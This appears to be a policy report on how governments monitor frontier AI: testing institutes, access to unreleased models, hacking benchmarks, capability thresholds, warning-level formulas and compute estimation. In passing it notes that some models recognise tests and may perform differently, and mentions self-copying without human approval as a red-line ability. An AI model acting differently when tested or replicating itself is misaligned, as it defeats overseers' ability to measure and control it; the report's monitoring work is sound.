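# Monitoring the capabilities of frontier AI and supporting its responsible development

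## What governments need to know about frontier AI, and how they came to measure it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build them. People use these models to write software, do research and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities can help an attacker break into a network or a novice handle dangerous chemicals. Monitoring frontier AI means finding out what current models can do, what the next ones will probably be able to do, and how carefully their developers test and release them. Since 2023, more than ten governments have set up bodies to do this.

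Those bodies rely on indicators. An indicator is a quantity measured repeatedly to track what AI can do or will soon be able to do, such as each new model's score on a test of hacking skill. Some indicators are tied to decisions through capability thresholds and warning levels. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless protections are in place. A warning level is a lower score, set low enough to leave time to act before a model reaches the threshold.

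### How a frontier model comes into being

A developer first gathers data and a very large number of specialised chips. Training begins with pre-training, in which a neural network receives text split into tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones) and predicts each next token. After every batch of text, the training software adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to improve its predictions. This continues for weeks or months, over trillions of tokens. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers also save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which they can test before training is complete.

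Pre-training alone produces a model that continues text. Developers then train it further by showing it examples of good answers, and later by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. Much of a model's skill at working alone comes from this further training, as does its habit of refusing dangerous requests. Safeguards are the measures that stop people from misusing a model. They consist of these refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring of use.

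Developers often use a finished or nearly finished model inside the company before anyone else sees it. During this stage, called internal deployment, staff use the model to write code and run experiments. They release it later, and not always to everyone at once. Most American developers sell access to a model and keep the weights private. Other developers publish the weights, and such an open-weight model cannot be recalled, because anyone may have a copy.

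How much outsiders can learn about a model changes from stage to stage. Chip purchases and data-centre construction are partly visible and hint at the size of coming models. Once training starts, outsiders can no longer follow the work. The checkpoints could answer many of a government's questions, but they sit on the developer's machines, and during internal deployment staff may work every day with capabilities that nobody outside has heard of. Governments first get regular access during pre-deployment testing, when testers examine a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards before outside users get it. In most countries this access is by agreement. After release, anyone with an account can run tests, but the safeguards hide part of what the model can do. For this reason, developers often give US government testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI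 Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If a model's weights are open, outsiders can examine everything, but by then it is too late to withhold the model.

### Two gaps in what people know

Developers have the test results, the usage records and the models themselves, and governments depend on what developers publish or agree to share. Giving governments access would close much of this familiar information gap.

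The other gap is that companies themselves do not fully know what their models can do. Training produces a model's abilities without anyone specifying them one by one, and the developer learns about them afterwards by testing. What testers find depends on elicitation, the effort they put into drawing out those abilities. They can give the model better tools, better prompts, more computing power or some extra training, and a weak attempt will miss abilities that a stronger one finds. Experts and officials discussed this at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The roundtable summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) record that participants thought further surprises very likely, including abilities that a model's own creators had neither predicted nor intended. They added that models can connect to other systems in so many combinations that nobody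 can foresee all the results before release. Even with access to all of a company's files, a government would therefore still have to run its own tests or pay someone to run them.

Germany ran into the first gap in April 2026. The American company Anthropic had just unveiled Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software, and was withholding it from the public for fear of misuse. *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026) reports that the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which is responsible for the country's cyber defences, expected the model to have significant consequences for the threat Germany faced and was in contact with the company. But the German government did not at first receive access to the model, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*, so it had to judge the danger without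 being able to run the model.

Even a government with access to a frontier model may lose it. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and defends military networks, was using versions of Mythos experimentally by August. By then, parts of the agency had temporarily lost access to a later version during an export-control dispute between Anthropic and the administration, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

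### The 2021 proposal

The idea that governments should measure AI themselves is older than the models that now worry them. Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic set it out in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), when the pressing examples were facial recognition, deepfakes and biased software. They observed that governments used inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI mostly called in experts after a problem had arisen. They considered this too slow and haphazard, since the field was constantly producing usable data in benchmark scores, research papers and published figures on computing.

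Their proposal depends on the difference between measuring and monitoring. Measuring means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, such as how well a system performs a task. Monitoring means repeating the measurement over time, so that policymakers learn of changes. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recently compared the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models, and found that two recent open models performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the same comparison had given a lag of six to ten months. Repeating it showed that the gap is narrowing, which a single measurement could not have shown, and which matters to anyone planning around how long a dangerous ability will stay behind a company's safeguards.

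Whittlestone and Clark wanted to monitor both systems already in use and new capabilities emerging from research. Their example for monitoring systems in use was face recognition. The Gender Shades project showed in 2018 that commercial systems performed unevenly across gender and skin type, and in 2019 NIST evaluated more than a hundred systems and again found large disparities. Both were one-time audits, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of such results. To track new capabilities, they suggested following benchmarks, publications and the inputs to research, especially computing power, because a jump in inputs may give an earlier warning than any test score.

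They advised governments to begin with small pilot projects, each meeting a known policy need. One pilot would examine whom existing AI datasets represent and fund new data to fill the gaps. Others would use publication records to judge a country's competitiveness, hold competitions to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems, count AI deployments in each sector, keep a national record of harms, or track who controls the talent, data and computing that AI development needs. They worried that a measurement office might be ignored by the rest of government. To prevent this, they recommended choosing the first projects according to policy demands, and keeping the objectives and core data under government control even where outside contractors did the work.

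They also made three predictions about what would follow if governments did nothing:

- Companies would take advantage of the missing oversight to deploy AI with harmful side effects, and governments would lack the tools to respond.
- The information gap would widen until some deployment caught policymakers unprepared, and hurried, ill-informed lawmaking would follow.
- Private interests would fill the gap with measurement schemes of their own, built around commercial needs.

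Governments did take some action, so later events are not a clean test of these predictions. The second prediction comes closest to what happened in the spring of 2026, when a company's model alarmed a government that had no means of examining it. The evidence on the third is mixed. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. It had already run about 30 frontier models on the test. A private firm that earns its money from testing did build this measure, but it worked in partnership with the US government's testing centre, and the government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). This is close to the division of labour Whittlestone and Clark had recommended.

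Governments have gone well beyond Whittlestone and Clark's proposal on access to AI models. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark said they were not seeking privileged access to companies' internal information. Officials would analyse commercially available systems with the same access as an ordinary customer, though industry might share confidential information about emerging security threats. That limit was reasonable in 2021, because so much of the evidence was public, but it would prevent officials from examining a model that is not on sale. By May 2026 CAISI, the US testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all the models".

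### The Bletchley agreement

The shift towards access came on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, when ten countries and the European Union met the leading developers and agreed to cooperate on testing the next generation of models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants. The countries included the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and the companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China is not on the list, although a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences had chaired a roundtable the day before.

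The governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluators test frontier models, before and after deployment, for capabilities that threaten national security or public safety. They planned to build their own testing capacity and to share results with other countries when it was safe. The companies agreed to support independent evaluation of the next iteration of their models. In a press release, the UK government presented this as a move away from relying solely on the companies to judge safety.

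Legally, this was a modest step. The governments' promises applied "depending on their circumstances", and no company faced a penalty for staying away. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that several participants already thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Some suggested that governments should test models early in their training runs as well as around release, and the meeting discussed new tools for forecasting a model's abilities before training begins. Outsiders see less of these early stages than of any later one.

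### Who does the measuring in late 2026

The United Kingdom launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. AISI is a directorate of the British science ministry, with about £66 million a year and higher pay than the rest of the civil service. It tests frontier models, often before release, and researches risks and safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri rate it highly in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), crediting its pre-deployment tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. They also note that AISI depends on developers' goodwill because it cannot compel a company to hand over a model. As a result, Wählisch argues in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026), an institute that criticises a developer too sharply may lose access to its next model, while the developer can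 advertise that the government tested its product without disclosing what the testers found.

The American counterpart has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, within NIST, and made its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The center's agreements and most of its published work use the older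 name, CAISI. The center is the industry's main point of contact in government and leads the unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks.

CAISI's position is weaker than that list of duties suggests. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff have been asked to report informally to the White House (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings, while others expect closer ties to bring the centre more influence and money. The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of how safely AI systems perform. In June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) had already written to two White House officials about reports that it had been ordered to stop. CAISI still issues guidance, including a draft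 on measuring how much a model helps its users, which is open for comment until February 2027.

The NSA handles classified work. Under the June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, its director decides which models have cyber abilities strong enough for special handling. The director also plays a leading role in setting that threshold. Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The agency is also a customer, and has reportedly used Mythos to test American military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in those of rival states.

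Unlike all of these, the European Union's AI Office is a regulator. It supervises the developers of general-purpose models and can enforce the EU's AI Act against them, so it does not have to rely on their goodwill alone to get information.

Many countries now have an institute of some kind, among them Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, India and Kenya. France joined four existing organisations into one. Germany's is among the newest. The National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create it, two years after Germany endorsed an international statement in favour of such institutes, and it has begun work in Berlin with staff from the BSI and the Federal Network Agency. On the government's behalf, it will assess the risks and opportunities of advanced models. It has no regulatory powers, partly so that developers will trust it with unreleased models.

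Both founding agencies, however, have enforcement powers, so a developer might worry that what it shares with the institute will reach the European Commission. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, therefore suggest that the institute give the two agencies only general findings about risk and keep details about particular developers confidential. This would protect the institute's access, but it would also make it harder for a regulator to act when the testers find something wrong with a particular model. Germany has not yet decided who would have the authority to demand a correction in that case.

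## Choosing indicators and setting warning levels

A testing institute with access to a frontier model could measure hundreds of things about it, but most of the results would not affect what a government does. To find a useful indicator, officials can start from a harm they want to prevent. They can work out which ability a model would need to cause that harm, or help someone cause it, and choose a test whose score rises with that ability. They can then set a warning level for the score and agree in advance what will happen when a model reaches it.

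### From a feared harm to a number

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, follow this chain for cyberattacks. They begin with the damage that each type of attack does in a year:

expected harm = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average damage from a success. An AI model can raise any of the three. The baseline without AI is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

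Suppose the feared harm is a criminal group taking over a company's whole network. The group has to get in, run its own code, move from machine to machine and carry out the data, and failure at any stage ends the attack. The attack's chance of success, P, is therefore the product of the stages' probabilities, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier stages succeeded. If, hypothetically, each of the four stages has a 60% chance, the attack has a 13% chance. Raising one stage to 100% increases that to 22%, whereas raising all four to 80% increases it to 41%. The ability to monitor is therefore that of carrying out an attack from beginning to end, which a test of one skill would not measure.

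To test this ability, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. With a budget of 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, averaged 11 steps, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16. Neither completed the attack. In April OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview later completed it in 6 of 10.

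Anterola and colleagues propose that any full completion within that token budget should trigger stronger safeguards. They prefer this to a threshold such as 5% because nobody has to defend a particular percentage. To guard against a single lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the Clopper–Pearson interval they name, one success in any number of attempts meets that condition, so a lucky run can still set off the trigger. An unlucky series of runs can also fail to set it off when it should, since a model that succeeds one time in five has about an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row.

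The trigger also comes late for a warning, since it fires only once a model has the ability. The average number of steps completed would have been a better indicator, because it was rising months before any model finished.

The harm estimate can also inform the last step, choosing what action to take. Anterola and colleagues calculate that unrestricted public access to AI at the level of Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of expected harm a year. To bring this below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release gives them. This percentage is only illustrative, because most of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions and their model leaves out what defenders gain from AI. Their finding that public access would add more than $1 billion of expected harm a year is more robust, since it holds across the whole range of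 baseline estimates.

Nearly three-quarters of the $68 billion comes from phishing, business fraud and common malware, which "The Last Ones" does not measure. A government concerned with total losses would need a second indicator for those.

### What makes an indicator useful

A good indicator tracks the real ability, leaves room for scores to rise, is hard to game, gives results in time and is affordable. Few candidates do well on all five. The table shows how Anterola and colleagues assessed some hacking tests on whether scores still had room to rise, whether outsiders had validated the test and whether it was relevant to actual risk.

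| Test | What the model must do | Best result | Verdict of Anterola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve self-contained hacking puzzles | About 93% | Excluded, no room to rise |
| The Last Ones | Complete a 32-step network attack | 22 steps on average | Main indicator |
| BountyBench | Carry out one phase of an attack | 5 of 47 tasks at the first try | Supporting indicator |
| CyberGym, full set | Demonstrate real software flaws in 1,507 tasks | About 20% | Candidate |
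| CyberGym, OpenAI's version | Solve a subset of those tasks | 81.8% | Excluded, no independent check |

Even the main indicator does not fully track the ability to carry out a real attack. AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with a foothold inside, so a success does not show that it could break into a well-guarded bank. The gap is wider in biology, where existing tests mostly cover knowledge and planning, and no widely accepted test covers the physical stages of making and using a weapon. Frontier models score about 52% on one virology test, compared with 22% for human experts, but this knowledge may add little to the danger as long as most attackers still fail at the laboratory work. Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet set a defensible numerical threshold for biological risk.

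An indicator should leave room for scores to rise, because a test that the best models nearly always pass cannot measure further improvement. Cybench has reached this point, and AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks is close to it.

*Resistance to gaming.* Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. A developer that wants a high score can train on similar tasks, and one that wants to stay below a threshold can test half-heartedly. The two CyberGym results show how much scores depend on which tasks a tester includes and how the tester runs them. Some models also now recognise tests and may perform differently when they do. Testers can limit the first two problems by fixing the tasks, tools and token budget in advance and having outsiders run the test.

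To time an eight-hour task, a tester must pay an expert for a full working day. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed experts on just over a third of its shorter hacking tasks and estimated the rest. The institute also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allows on its simulated networks. The limit keeps results comparable across models but understates what the newest ones can do.

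### Leading and lagging indicators

Leading indicators change before harm occurs, so they can give timely warning, while lagging indicators change afterwards. Crime statistics lag and are incomplete. The $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2024 was a small fraction of the estimated worldwide damage. Press reports of AI incidents can come sooner. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) treats them as a possible early signal but warns that they do not fully measure actual harm.

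Test scores are available before attacks occur, but only after a model has been trained. Chip purchases and training compute provide earlier signals, but these are less closely connected to the harm, since nobody can tell from the size of a data centre whether the model trained there will be good at hacking.

Warning signals must come earlier when the damage is hard to undo. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by Chinese experts with foreign contributors, recommends a fast response to frequent, fast-spreading harms. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing before deployment against capability thresholds set in advance. On that reasoning, incident reports are a sensible basis for policy on AI-assisted fraud but not on biological weapons.

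### Thresholds on compute, capability and risk

In Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify thresholds for the risks of frontier AI, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (OECD, 2025). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, then asked experts what kind of thresholds these should be. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers that 166 people from government, companies, universities and civil society gave in autumn 2024. They rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

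A compute threshold applies to any model trained with more than a set number of operations. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to pick out models that may pose systemic risks. Developers know how much compute they plan to use before they begin training, and outsiders can check that amount more easily than they can check a model's abilities. But compute is a crude guide to danger, and a threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years, and at the fastest rate in about seven months.

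The experts only weakly supported having compute thresholds (0.28). They agreed more strongly that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20), and they supported using it to choose models for closer examination (0.68). People from companies slightly opposed this last use (−0.17), while everyone else supported it (0.79).

Respondents supported capability thresholds more strongly (1.13), chiefly as a sign that a model needs more protection (1.21). They agreed just as strongly that weaknesses in current tests make these thresholds hard to set and apply. Some also wanted "red lines" for abilities that are unacceptable whatever the protections, such as a model's ability to copy itself without human approval.

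A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm directly. The US aviation regulator, for example, allows failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once per billion flight hours. In February 2025 AISI and the OECD brought people from aviation and nuclear power together with AI developers, and the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises the discussion. Some participants doubted that anyone could calculate such a figure for general-purpose systems that keep changing and have little accident history. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its engineers began discussing thresholds. Participants also noted that any threshold contains a judgement about how safe is safe enough, which a precise probability can hide.

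Experts in the survey wanted risk estimates to inform release decisions (1.22), but were evenly balanced on a strict rule against releasing any model that exceeds a risk threshold (0.00). They worried that companies would play down risks to stay within the threshold (1.44).

These results support using compute to select the models to examine, a risk estimate to help decide which ability would be too dangerous, and tests to establish whether a model has it. The weak step is getting from risk to ability, where the cyber example had to rely on assumed numbers.

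### Deriving the warning level

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) applies the idea of a warning level to a government-led AI project. Staff would have to report a capability when it reaches a set level below the one at which the risk becomes unacceptable. The gap between the two levels depends on how long the response takes and how fast the indicator is rising.

Suppose that a response takes L months and that the indicator doubles every D months. If officials receive a warning at level W, the indicator will have reached W × 2^(L/D) by the time their response is ready. That should be no higher than the threshold T, which gives

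W = T / 2^(L/D)

One suitable indicator is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI uses a probability of 80% for hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026, every 4.7 months. The table applies both doubling times to a threshold of 8 hours. The threshold and the response times are illustrative, and no government has adopted them.

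| Response time (L) | Warning level if D = 8 months | Warning level if D = 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.8 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 9 months | 3.7 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 12 months | 2.8 hours | 1.4 hours |

L has to include all the time between when the indicator crosses the warning level and when protections work. For cyberattacks, this could include confirming the result, briefing hospitals and power companies, and giving them time to repair their systems. L also includes the wait for the next test. If testers measure the indicator only every three months, a nine-month response can take twelve months. With the faster doubling time, that lowers the warning level from 2.1 hours to 1.4.

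An error in D can leave a government with much less notice than it planned for. One that had used the November estimate would have set its warning level at 3.7 hours and expected nine months' notice. Because the horizon was actually doubling every 4.7 months, it would have had a little over five months.

The formula also assumes smooth exponential growth, and in spring 2026 growth was not smooth. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both of its earlier trends, and could not say whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of writing working attacks, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend. A jump of that size on the time horizon would use up seven of the nine months' notice. Such a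 jump could also happen without a new model, since a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" twice as often as the one AISI had first tested.

Capabilities near the threshold are also hard to measure because AISI has few long tasks. Only six take an expert 8 hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the small token budget, so it had probably passed the illustrative threshold already, though AISI could not tell by how much. A government choosing a threshold now would need longer tasks before it could use the formula. It would also have to state the token budget, because a model that reaches 2 hours on 2.5 million tokens may complete much longer tasks for an attacker who uses forty times as many.

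It is prudent to assume the shortest doubling time consistent with the evidence. Some early warnings will prove needless, so the steps that follow them should require few resources and be easy to reverse. More frequent testing and briefings for defenders meet both criteria, while restrictions on release can wait for stronger evidence.

Officials also need to settle who takes those steps. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points to climate negotiations, where disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether the world has crossed it, can block joint action. It argues that states must know who will act, and with what authority and resources, well before a threshold is crossed. Vague thresholds make disagreements about whether they have been crossed more likely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only one of the thresholds in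 Anthropic's policy had a number attached, with no indication of how the company would measure it.

### General scales and indicators of a single danger

Each indicator so far concerns one kind of harm. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators instead compare AI with the range of human abilities. Nine scales rate how well AI uses language, deals with people, solves problems, creates new things, reflects critically on its own thinking, learns and remembers, sees, handles objects and controls robots. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved (level 1) to matching every aspect of the human ability (level 5).

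More than 50 experts developed the scales over five years. OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that a rating describes the best AI of the time, and that systems must perform reliably at a level to earn it. Language and vision have many established tests, but creativity and social interaction have few, so experts filled the gaps with their own judgement. The OECD placed current systems between levels 2 and 3, but it fixed those ratings in November 2024. Of the models in the cyber example, only GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that year, was available by then. It averaged fewer than two steps of "The Last Ones" on a smaller token budget. OECD's *From PISA to AI* acknowledges that the ratings need updating and promises new ones for early 2026.

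The scales suit questions about slower changes in work and schooling. *The OECD AI Exposure Measure* compares them with the demands of different occupations and finds that AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of routine administrative and information work. Human abilities change little, so the scales should stay meaningful as individual benchmarks are replaced. Officials can also read the scales without interpreting test scores.

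Broad scales are too coarse to warn of a particular danger. Progress on a five-level scale can't be measured as a doubling time, and a model could become far better at hacking without moving up a level in problem solving. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that abilities may stay uneven, with dangerous ones arriving before general intelligence. But an indicator of one danger covers only a harm that somebody has thought of. Broad scales give a government some chance of noticing an unexpected advance, which it can then examine with a more specific test.

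### The case for watching research automation first

If a government can track only a few indicators, the first might be how far AI has taken over AI research. Much of the argument for this comes from *The Closing Window*, a paper by Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Barnett proposes tracking chips before recommending "particular attention to progress in AI research automation and other dangerous capabilities", and does not strictly rank research automation first.

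Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which a government can find and monitor, but a few chips are enough to run the finished model. Restraint is therefore much easier before training than after it. A model able to do AI research would remove that advantage, because people could run it on modest hardware to find ways of training dangerous models with less compute. Limits on what human researchers may work on would also become much less effective. A government could not reliably undo the creation of such a model, since nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone.

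The warning-level formula gives another reason, because research automation could shorten the doubling time, D, for every other danger at once. If it halved a doubling time of 4.7 months, the warning level for an 8-hour threshold and a nine-month response would drop from 2.1 hours to about 34 minutes. Warning levels for hacking or biology that ignore research automation could therefore all be too high.

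Research automation is harder to measure than hacking. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold at which a model makes AI progress run at least five times faster than its earlier trend for three months. They calculate that progress at Anthropic up to Mythos Preview ran at about 2.7 times the trend. They concede that the measure is retrospective, because the improvement it records came before the new model could contribute to research. It also cannot separate the effect of automation from that of more chips. Earlier signs would have to come from companies' internal records, which most governments cannot demand.

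Barnett also admits that no reliable indicator exists before the point of no return, and therefore urges governments to act before there is a clear signal. That weakens the case for relying on any indicator of research automation as an alarm. Which indicators should come first also depends on the aim. Barnett wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, and accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training is less useful to those content with less assurance. A cyber agency protecting hospitals from attacks this year has good reason to put hacking tests first. It would still need to know about research automation, because a change there would be a reason to recalculate its warning levels before the hacking scores showed any acceleration.

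## Seeing the next generation before it is trained

To learn about the next generation of models, a government has to look at the chips, data centres, electricity and money that developers are gathering to build it. Developers need a year or more to put these in place and cannot easily hide them.

### Chips, buildings and money

Analysts express computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned around 71% of the world's total capacity.

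Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how outsiders measure the data centres that house these chips. In satellite images, analysts can tell a large AI site from a warehouse by its cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. They count and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and from that how much power its computers draw. They then estimate the number of chips by dividing this power by the amount needed to run each chip of the kind the owner has been buying. About 80% of the power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Analysts also use air-quality permits, which list the backup generators and often include blueprints.

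Such estimates can correct a company's own account. In January 2026 there were claims that xAI's Colossus 2 was the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Satellite images suggested that it had only 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, which drew on Epoch AI's analysis.

Overhead imagery gives an incomplete picture. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It lists only sites where construction has begun, so it covers at most the next two or three years. It can also miss smaller sites, and analysts often do not know who will use a building. For example, Epoch AI names no user for a site at Cedar Rapids that is due to reach 3.5 million H100 equivalents in November 2027, more than four times the capacity of the largest site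 in May 2026.

Computing capacity sets only a loose upper limit on the size of a training run. Meta's Prometheus site had about 760,000 H100 equivalents in May 2026. Running all of them on one model for 90 days, at 30% of their peak speed, would perform about 3.5 × 10^27 operations. That is seven times the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. But developers divide their chips among many uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly in 2025 between research and serving its users. Even within research, the run that produces a released model takes a small share. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts that share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax.

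Spending gives a similar picture of the whole industry. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at nearly $700 billion for the year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI expects its capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Figures like these give a testing institute reason to expect larger models, but they don't show which company will train one next, or when.

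### Estimating a single training run

A developer that has chosen the size of its model and its training data can calculate the training compute in advance:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counted again each time the developer reuses them. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

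A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is above one legal threshold, 10^25 FLOP, and below another, 10^26. But many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If this model used 40 billion parameters per token, it would need 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below both thresholds.

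Outsiders seldom know N and D, because leading developers have largely stopped publishing them. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two other methods. In one, analysts who know the hardware multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach, typically 30% to 50% in large runs. For example, 16,000 H100 chips running at 40% would complete the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in about 66 days. An analyst who knew the chips and the dates but not the 40%, and so assumed 30% to 50%, would estimate between 2.7 × 10^25 and 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

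When even the hardware is unknown, analysts estimate a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is public. This works only after the model is released. It also assumes that the developer's methods were about as efficient as everyone else's, and governments often want to find out whether that is true.

Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three classes of confidence. Applied to the example, they give these 90% ranges:

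| Confidence | Margin of error | Range around 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 3.6 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 1.2 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^27 |

The estimate for GPT-4 is in the widest class because it is based on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. Even in the narrowest class, an outsider could not be sure that the example is below 10^26. A regulator that relies on a compute threshold therefore needs the developer's own figure and some way to check it.

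### Why compute became the legal trigger

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for training compute at 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains why compute is useful to regulators. Frontier models require it, and large clusters are easy to detect. Officials can count operations, but not ideas. Governments can also withhold chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Finally, few companies are involved, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

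*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what a regulator can measure. A compute threshold is not meant to mark the exact point at which a model becomes dangerous. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) goes further and argues that compute and cost may be the only tenable measures until governments can evaluate models well. It adds that banning some uses of a model calls for carefully weighing the benefits and drawbacks, while requiring a developer to register a large model does little harm even if the model proves harmless.

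Since then, AISI and CAISI have shown that governments can evaluate models, which weakens the argument for relying on compute once a model has been trained. Compute keeps its advantage before training, when there is no model to evaluate.

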